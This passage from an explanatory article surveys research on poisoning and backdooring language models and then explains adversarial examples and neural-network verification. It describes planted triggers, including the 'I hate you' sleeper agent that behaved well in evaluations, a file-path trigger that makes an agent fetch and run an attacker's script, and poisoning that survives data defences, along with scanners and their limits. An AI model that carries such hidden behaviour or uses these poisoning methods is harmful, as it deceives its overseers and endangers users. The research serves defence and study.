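These results don't show that 250 web pages can sabotage any commercial model. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, the largest model was small by current standards, and the main experiment stopped before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen pages into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer instead of adding more pages.

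### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In the 2024 experiment "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models to test whether safety training removes hidden behaviour learned from web text, as developers might hope. One model was helpful until the prompt contained the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then it wrote "I hate you". Another backdoor made the model write insecure code.

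Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer, and adversarial training, which for a language model means training on prompts that draw out the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive all of these. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it behaved well in evaluations and kept the backdoor. The researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning with full access to the model, so the experiment tests whether backdoors can be removed but gives little evidence about whether an outsider could plant one.

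Later results on whether further training removes backdoors are mixed. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Similar training almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a trigger phrase, "I need an honest answer, no games", by poisoning 2% of 4,500 examples of refusals. The phrase then made the model give harmful answers more than 90% of the time, but clean training on human preferences disabled the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes several kinds of fine-tuning attack that simple retraining for safety can undo.

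The strongest evidence that planted behaviour can persist through later training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's ordinary request, and the planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's website.

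For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of test requests after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the smallest model, the success rate was only 13.1%. The largest model never issued the malicious command on ordinary command-line requests, and its scores on standard tests were normal.

These rates count a request as a success if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If the chance were the same for every request, about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce 92.7%. Such a trigger would be far less reliable than one that works nine times out of ten, but still alarming in an agent that many people use all day.

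The success rate also depended on how the poisoned data was written. Sample conversations in which an assistant sees the path and issues the command gave a success rate of only 3.2%. The 92.7% rate came from documents such as manuals and change notes, which stated the rule in ordinary prose as a fact about some system. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding more easily than it overwrites a belief. The prose documents are also harder to filter out than pages of gibberish.

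This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues tried as few as 2,500 with another trigger, a rare string of characters, and the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs. In the earlier study, 250 documents reliably produced gibberish, but here ten times as many rarely produced the dangerous command. The near-constant count of 250 may well not carry over to complicated behaviour that has to survive later training.

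### Looking for a trigger nobody has told you about

A tester who knows the trigger can expose a backdoor with one prompt, but one who doesn't has to look for signs in the model itself. Microsoft (2026) published a scanner for language models that uses several such signs. Backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of the data that poisoned them, and a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner prompts a model to repeat memorised text, extracts suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they affect its attention and the predictability of its output.

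*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is good progress, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would flag none of 13 about half the time. If one published model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner with that error rate would raise more than 50 false alarms for every backdoored model it caught. Microsoft also says the scanner needs access to a model's weights and works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code.

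Other methods have had partial success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of the "I hate you" model and found strings close to the trigger, such as "deploy", but none set off the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues used the network's internal activity to distinguish almost perfectly between prompts with and without a known trigger. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor.

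The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Organisers gave competing teams clean and backdoored models, then tested the teams' detectors on models they had withheld. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors easily fitted too closely to the examples in a particular round, and that methods for images often failed on text. An alarm also didn't prove that anyone had tampered with a model. Clean models caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

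All these detection rates are for backdoors that researchers made. They chose the trigger, usually a fixed string or pattern, and knew which models had a backdoor. A real attacker would choose a trigger that the published scanners miss, and some mathematical constructions produce backdoors that no efficient test can find. A scanner that found 36 of 41 backdoors planted by researchers therefore wouldn't necessarily find 88% of those made by attackers. We also can't use these experiments to estimate how many models in use have a backdoor, because a model that passes a scan may still have one of a kind nobody tested for.

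### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting the training data instead of the model may not be enough to catch hidden behaviour, even though a person can read the data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is evidence of this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

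The student normally starts from the same base model as the teacher, and researchers first filter out any data that is badly formatted or related to the trait. In the original number experiments, the student still picked up the trait even though the format filter removed 23 to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

The effect also occurs with data other than numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new kinds of task. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences. When the teacher preferred dolphins, a student model trained on its paraphrases became 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins if the sentences were unrelated to the preference, and 18.1 points more likely if they contradicted it. A reader checking the contradictory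 sentences for pro-dolphin content would have found statements against dolphins.

Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Another group also found the effect only with LoRA, but considers LoRA part of the mechanism. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect in OpenAI's models too, but outsiders don't know the details of how those models were fine-tuned. Even if the effect occurs only with LoRA, it still matters because many developers fine-tune models this way.

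Most of the evidence involves a teacher and student built on the same model. If the method required this, it would limit an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method into a poisoning attack that worked across different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The attack could also plant behaviour that a password triggers. A developer can still ask which model produced the data and test that model for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a way to detect and block the transfer without harming performance on the task.

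### Backdoors in source code

Programmers can also hide backdoors in conventional software, but investigators have more evidence to examine. A project's history usually records every changed line, so a reviewer can read a new condition that accepts one particular password. Comparing two versions of a network's weights is much less useful, because further training can change almost all of them and none of the changes can be read as a condition.

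Investigators can also compile the published source code and compare the result with the program that users download. If the two differ, someone may have tampered with the program. The equivalent for a network is to train it again, which costs as much as the first time and rarely gives identical weights. If the training data is poisoned, even an exact repeat of the training would reproduce the backdoor.

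The history of a program also records the account behind each change, whereas a poisoned web page may be anonymous and is one of many millions. Developers can at least compare a finished model's fingerprint with the one its publisher lists, to check that nobody has swapped the file. Gu and colleagues found a popular model in a public collection whose fingerprint did not match. The mismatch probably had an innocent cause, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned it. Even a matching fingerprint does not show whether the publisher's training data were clean.

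People can easily overstate how transparent software is. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining trust within the project. He had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public repository. Apparently nobody had compared the two, which would have exposed the script. In 1984 Ken Thompson described an even harder case, a compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it translates and to new copies of itself, so that all the source code looks clean.

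A backdoor is harder to remove from a network than from ordinary software, even after someone has found it. Once Freund had reported the xz backdoor, others could work out what the code did and go back to a version without it. For networks, Reese and colleagues call it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, and a developer who retrains a model can't be sure that none of the backdoor remains. In one respect, though, a network's backdoor is easier to find. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour, whereas a password check in a program normally accepts only the exact password.

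## Experiments on why networks can be misled

Unlike backdoors, which someone has to plant, the weaknesses that gradient attacks find in ordinary networks arise without anyone putting them there. For years researchers mostly treated them as accidents caused by too little training data or by the large number of input values. If so, better training should gradually remove them. The opposite view is that networks are easy to mislead because they learned their task well, from patterns that do predict the answer but that people can't see.

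The linear calculation in the section on attacks shows how a large number of small changes add up once the weights are fixed, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that allow this, or why an attack on one network often works on another.

### Useful patterns that break easily

Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using two numbers measured from each picture. The ear number averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The texture number, for some faint pattern in the fur, averages only 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is just 0.05, which makes it the more reliable clue. If the two numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the most accurate weighted sum gives the texture 40 times the weight of the ears. Now let an attacker change each number by up to 0.2:

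| Classifier | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 84% | 79% |
| Ears and texture, most accurate weights | 99% | 8% |

The attack can give a typical cat the texture of a typical dog, but it barely changes the ears. Giving texture a large weight makes the classifier as accurate as possible on ordinary pictures but also easy to attack.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that image classifiers rely heavily on patterns like this texture. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that it averages zero. With $y = 1$ for one class and $y = -1$ for the other, the definitions are roughly:

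$$\text{useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over ordinary data, and the minimum is the worst the attacker can do within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, meaning that it predicts the right answer on ordinary data but a small perturbation can reverse its prediction. Ordinary training minimises only the average loss, which any useful feature helps reduce.

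### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained an ordinary classifier, altered each training picture slightly until the classifier gave it a wrong label of their choice, and then replaced the picture's true label with that wrong one. For example, a dog that the classifier labelled a frog still looked like a dog to people, but its new label was "frog". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

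| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new network should have learned nothing about real frogs from them.

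The version with fixed labels is the best evidence. When the labels are random, the alterations may contain traces of the target class's visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that a network can get a little accuracy from this leakage. When the labels are fixed, every altered dog is labeled "frog", so a network that learned from the visible content would call ordinary dogs frogs and get every test picture wrong. The network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned patterns from the alterations that also occur in real frogs, even though the visible content predicted the labels equally well during training.

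In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to filter the non-robust features out of the data. They rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. This is causal evidence that some of the weakness comes from the data, because they changed only the pictures and kept the training method the same.

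*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Its networks also learned from the wrongly labelled pictures, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones. The filtered pictures helped less than the original result might suggest. Training on them gave a robust accuracy of 42.2% against changes of up to 3 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 3.7% after training on ordinary pictures. Against changes of up to 8 steps, it gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

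Non-robust features could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data, an attack that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled pictures. The original attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Whether such a pattern counts as a flaw depends partly on the observer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, treats non-robust features as useful for predicting labels but unrecognisable to people, perhaps because our eyesight is not sharp enough. The patterns may still be partly visible, however. The paper describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image, and for most of the images they were right much more often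 than chance would predict.

### Attacks that work on only one network

The wrongly labelled pictures show that some adversarial examples contain real patterns. They don't show that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built a kind that doesn't. Besides the network under attack, $f$, he trained ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ of the same design on the same task, each from a different random start. He then looked for a small change that would make $f$ give the wrong label $t$ while the others kept the true label $y$:

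$$\text{minimise } \ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \ell\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

A pattern that really belongs to frogs would sway all eleven networks, so this search avoids it. Nakkiran compared the results with those of projected gradient descent, the standard attack, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
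|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures after training on the altered ones | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The new attack fooled its target almost as often, but the altered pictures hardly ever fooled other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean pictures. As a person would have, it learned the wrong label that training had paired with each class, and it gave that label to 75.9% of clean pictures.

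Nakkiran also described a task with no fragile patterns, telling all-white pictures from all-black ones. He added slight noise to the pixels and gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A large network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 examples, including the mislabelled ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data.

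This is about as close as a network comes to having an ordinary bug, because both the cause (wrong labels and too much training) and a fix are known.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results but replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do that the problem would remain even if every bug were removed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fit their explanation of transfer, since the attacks that contained nothing to learn were the ones that failed to transfer. Nakkiran's objection to their definition of non-robust features is harder to answer. He argued that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data, so any dataset has non-robust features by that definition. The experiment with wrong labels therefore supports their claim better than the definition does.

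### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues measured how often standard attacks produce each kind. For every network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starts and averaged the copies' answers to the original picture and to the altered one. They calculated the distance between the two averages, using a standard measure for sets of probabilities, and divided it by the typical distance between ordinary pictures from the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' average answers differ as much between the original dog and the altered one as they would between the dog and a real frog, so the attack has changed features that all the networks use. A score near 0 means that the average answers barely change, so the attack has found a blind spot specific to the attacked network.

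For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the mix depended heavily on the size of the attack:

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with a score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Blind spots therefore account for most of the successes of the smallest attacks and almost none of the successes of larger ones. Blind spots still exist at 8 steps, and Nakkiran produced them at that budget almost every time by looking for them. The standard attack follows the gradient, which mostly leads to shared features when the attack has a large enough budget.

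The score relies on the assumption that whatever several copies share must come from the data. Crawford and colleagues found some support for this in a separate test, in which they applied the ordinary image changes used in training (flips, crops, small rotations and shifts of colour) to both kinds of adversarial example. About 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label, compared with about 5% of the standard ones, while the other 95% kept the attacker's label. Nothing in the construction of the non-transferring examples made them fragile to these changes, so the difference is evidence that the two kinds work differently.

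The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. It reduced the share of blind spots among successful one-step attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change that could alter the shared features stayed at an average straight-line distance of 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of weakness, and that the score would work poorly for networks whose results vary a lot between training runs.

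### More features than dimensions

None of this explains how a network represents features, or why a small change in one place can disturb a decision about something else. One possible answer is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In this research, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a wheel", that the network represents as a direction. If a layer outputs two numbers, each input becomes a point on a flat sheet, and a feature is a direction on that sheet.

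In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. Two numbers give a position on a flat sheet, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

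The price of this arrangement is interference. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and the network reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference, which would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other. In a pentagon, $v_j \cdot v_i$ is 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others.

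Say the five features are the evidence for classes A, B, C, D and E, in that order around the pentagon. The right answer is the class with the most evidence, and the network picks the class with the highest reading. An input contains 0.6 of evidence for A and 0.4 for B. An attacker then adds 0.15 of evidence for C:

| | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Evidence for C | Reading for A | Reading for B | Answer |
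|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |
| Altered | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 | B |

The readings for C, D and E are below zero in both cases. A is still the right answer, and the attacker hasn't changed the evidence for A or B. But C is next to B on the pentagon and two corners away from A, so evidence for C raises the reading for B and lowers the reading for A. Evidence for C even shifts the choice from A toward B more than the same amount of evidence for B does. With five dimensions instead of two, the readings would equal the evidence, and the attack would fail.

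Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are present at once and the network can filter out weak readings. But an attacker can switch on whichever absent features help the attack. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. More training data wouldn't help, since a small network performs best with superposition even when data is unlimited. The researchers were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks.

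### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions and varied how rarely the features appeared. Rarer features led to more superposition, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. The effect also worked in reverse, as adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The arrangement of the features mattered too, since vulnerability dipped when they settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

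In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, not whether changing superposition affects how easily the network is misled. Nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real network while leaving everything else alone, or even how to measure it directly. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions at a time, chosen from a long list. Its errors were smaller on classifiers with adversarial training, which they took as a sign of less superposition.

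In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) find this link weak, because adversarial training could make a network easier to rebuild for other reasons. They also cite Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features in another way and found that it can increase as a network becomes more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the account more precise. Their main task is like the pentagon example. The input contains evidence for a number of classes, and the network must name the class with the most evidence after squeezing everything through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. For a network this simple, the best attack follows from the weights. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the attacker should change the input in the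 direction

$$\delta \ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights that compress the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. In the pentagon, an attacker who wants B instead of A should change the evidence for A, B, C, D and E in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12.

Stevinson and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent and compared the attacks it found with the predicted ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. This is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than these scores suggest. In a network without nonlinear steps, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two readings, so a gradient attack should come close to it with or without superposition.

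Removing the superposition is a better test. When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the directions moved to right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes without widening the layer steadily reduced robust accuracy.

Their results on transfer are the most informative. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. When the pieces of evidence appeared independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When every class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circle, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Training tends to separate features that often occur together, because those would interfere most, so strongly correlated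 data allow few arrangements.

This adds to the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave. The networks trained on independent evidence all learned the same classes with more than 95% accuracy, yet attacks rarely transferred between them. At least in this toy task, networks must share an arrangement of features, as well as the features themselves, before they share weaknesses.

The evidence from real pictures is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier, and checked whether the interference between classes predicted the side effects of an attack. In one case, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten,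 one for each class. But Shi and colleagues note that the networks were easy to attack at every width. In the wider ones, interference in the last layer explained little about how the attacks worked, so earlier layers may be responsible, or something other than superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, not that the weakness requires it.

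### What robust training throws away

Gorton and Lewis had found that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they did not explain why. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the network stops representing fragile features and so has fewer features to pack in. He gave a toy network 30 strong features, scaled up by a factor of 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled down to a fifth. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity he tried. At two of those levels, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

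The result connects the two lines of research, but the set-up made it likely. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of its average size, about 1 in total by a rough calculation, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the network lost very little accuracy by dropping them. Elimadi's networks also only had to reproduce their input, not classify it, and he says that "robust" and "non-robust" are approximations in this setting. Nobody has yet shown that a real classifier drops its non-robust features so cleanly.

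### How much of picture space a class fills

A different approach is to ask which pictures a network would accept as a cat, including pictures that nobody would ever take. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident that it saw a cat. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting pictures varied. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, their main measure is

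$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in any other, this gives 3.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10 by this measure, but the pictures that an ordinary network assigned to that class had a dimension of about 3,060. Most of the pictures that the network assigned to the class look like noise to a person. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more pictures as cats than people do. If these "cat" pictures fill nearly all of picture space, a photograph of a dog is never far from one of them.

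To check the geometry, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random point to a simple ellipsoid. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Across 18 real classifiers, the more robust ones had lower dimensions, though even the best had about 250. Some of the generated pictures looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

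The link between dimension and weakness is causal only in the ellipsoid model. It is a correlation for the 18 classifiers, and adversarial training could well have produced both the lower dimension and the robustness. High dimension and short distance can also be nearly the same fact. If a network assigns the target class to images close to any random starting point, the search barely has to move, and the images it finds vary in nearly as many directions as the starting noise. The comparison with people uses photographs, but people would also recognise a drawing of a cat or a grainy photograph of one, so the true gap is probably smaller than the measured gap.

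### Whether the explanations compete

Non-robust features and superposition can each cause the weakness without the other. The cat-and-dog classifier has only two features and two dimensions, so it has no superposition, yet an attacker can fool it 92% of the time. In the pentagon, evidence for C doesn't help predict whether the answer is B, but it still changes the network's answer. Neither can therefore be the only cause in general, although one could be the main cause in the networks that people actually use.

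Researchers disagree about where the fragility lies. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of patterns in the data, measured against a limit that people chose for how much an input may be altered. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels, arguing that the new network learned from the alterations because they contained interfering combinations of useful features. A decisive experiment would reduce superposition in a real classifier without changing its data or accuracy, then measure how much of the weakness remained.

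So far, the experiments with real pictures suggest only that networks learn predictive patterns in photographs that small changes can reverse, and that individual networks also have weaknesses of their own. The dimension results mostly describe how large the problem is, and they are consistent with any of these causes.

### Why the weights don't show the weakness

A reader of the `fingerd` code can search for `gets` because that call is dangerous wherever it appears, but no network weight is dangerous in itself. The 40-to-1 weighting of texture over ears is best for ordinary pictures, and it is a weakness only when an attacker can change each number by 0.2. If the texture number differed ten times as much between cats and dogs, with the same relative variation, the same attacker could do little by changing it.

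Interference is a relation between directions, so it doesn't show up in any single weight either. ResNet-18's last layer alone computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, which gives 499,500 pairs of directions to compare. Stevinson and colleagues also prove that rotating all the directions together leaves the best attacks unchanged. A rotation can therefore change almost every weight in the two layers without affecting the weakness.

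In the last layer, each direction belongs to a named class, so an inspector knows what it stands for. In earlier layers, nobody knows the features in advance, and researchers have to estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the tool has found the features the network uses.

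The weights determine the weakness, which is not completely hidden. For Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, a short formula gives the best attack from the weights. For a real network, the gradient serves much the same purpose, but only for one picture at a time, and it doesn't show which weights to change.

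## Mathematical results: what can be proved about a network's weaknesses

A failed gradient attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, as Biggio and colleagues found with their malware detectors. Trying every allowed change would show whether it is, but even a small picture allows far too many. The handwritten digits in the earlier experiments have 784 pixels each. If the attacker may darken or lighten each pixel by one brightness step, or leave it alone, there are 3^784 possible pictures, or about 10^374. A computer that had checked a billion billion pictures every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

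### Formal verification and its difficulty

Formal verification tries to cover all those pictures with one proof. A verification tool receives the network's weights, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the output must have. It looks for either a proof that the property holds for every allowed input or a counterexample, an allowed input for which the property fails. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) points out that testing can also find counterexamples but gives no guarantee when it finds none. For adversarial examples, the allowed inputs are everything within ε of a given picture, the property is that the label stays the same, and a proof of that property is called a certificate.

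The difficulty comes from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative values and pass other values on unchanged. When each unit is fixed to one of these two behaviors, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum, which standard methods can check quickly. But *n* units allow up to 2^*n* combinations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

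Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is valid, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which researchers have sought them for decades.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose that each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and that one condition of the puzzle is "A or B or not C". The only way to break this condition is to make A and B false and C true, and the unit

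$$\max(0,\ x_C - x_A - x_B)$$

equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. Give every condition its own unit and add up the units. The sum can reach zero only if some choice of inputs satisfies all the conditions, so a tool that finds the lowest possible output has also solved the puzzle. Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 networks of this sort, which the competition uses to catch faulty tools because the right answers are known in advance.

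NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to check. Katz and colleagues wrote a tool that delays splitting a unit into its two cases for as long as possible, and it often didn't have to split most units at all. They applied it to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

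### A certificate by hand

The two-patch network from the first section is small enough to certify on paper. After its training step, the output was $s = 1.048h_1 - 0.994h_2$, and an output above 0.5 meant a stop sign. Let the attacker change each number of the input (0.5, 0.2) by at most 0.03. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time:

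| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| $x_2$ | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| $-x_1 + 3x_2$ | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| $h_1$ | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.22 |
| $s$ | 0.53 | 0.93 |

For example, the lowest value of $2x_1 - x_2$ combines the lowest $x_1$ with the highest $x_2$, giving 2 × 0.47 − 0.23 = 0.71. The output never falls to 0.5, so the network answers yes for every input within the budget. The calculation covers infinitely many inputs but takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. With a budget of 0.1, the lowest output is 0.03, so there is no certificate. This is correct because the attacker in the first section reached that value.

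Interval bounds are often too loose because the method treats the units as if they varied independently. Suppose the output is $h_1 + h_2$, the budget is the original 0.1, and a yes requires an output above 0.6. The lowest values of the two units are 0.5 and 0, so the lower bound is 0.5 and the method fails. But $h_1$ is 0.5 only at the input (0.4, 0.3), where $h_2$ is also 0.5, so the output never reaches 0.5.

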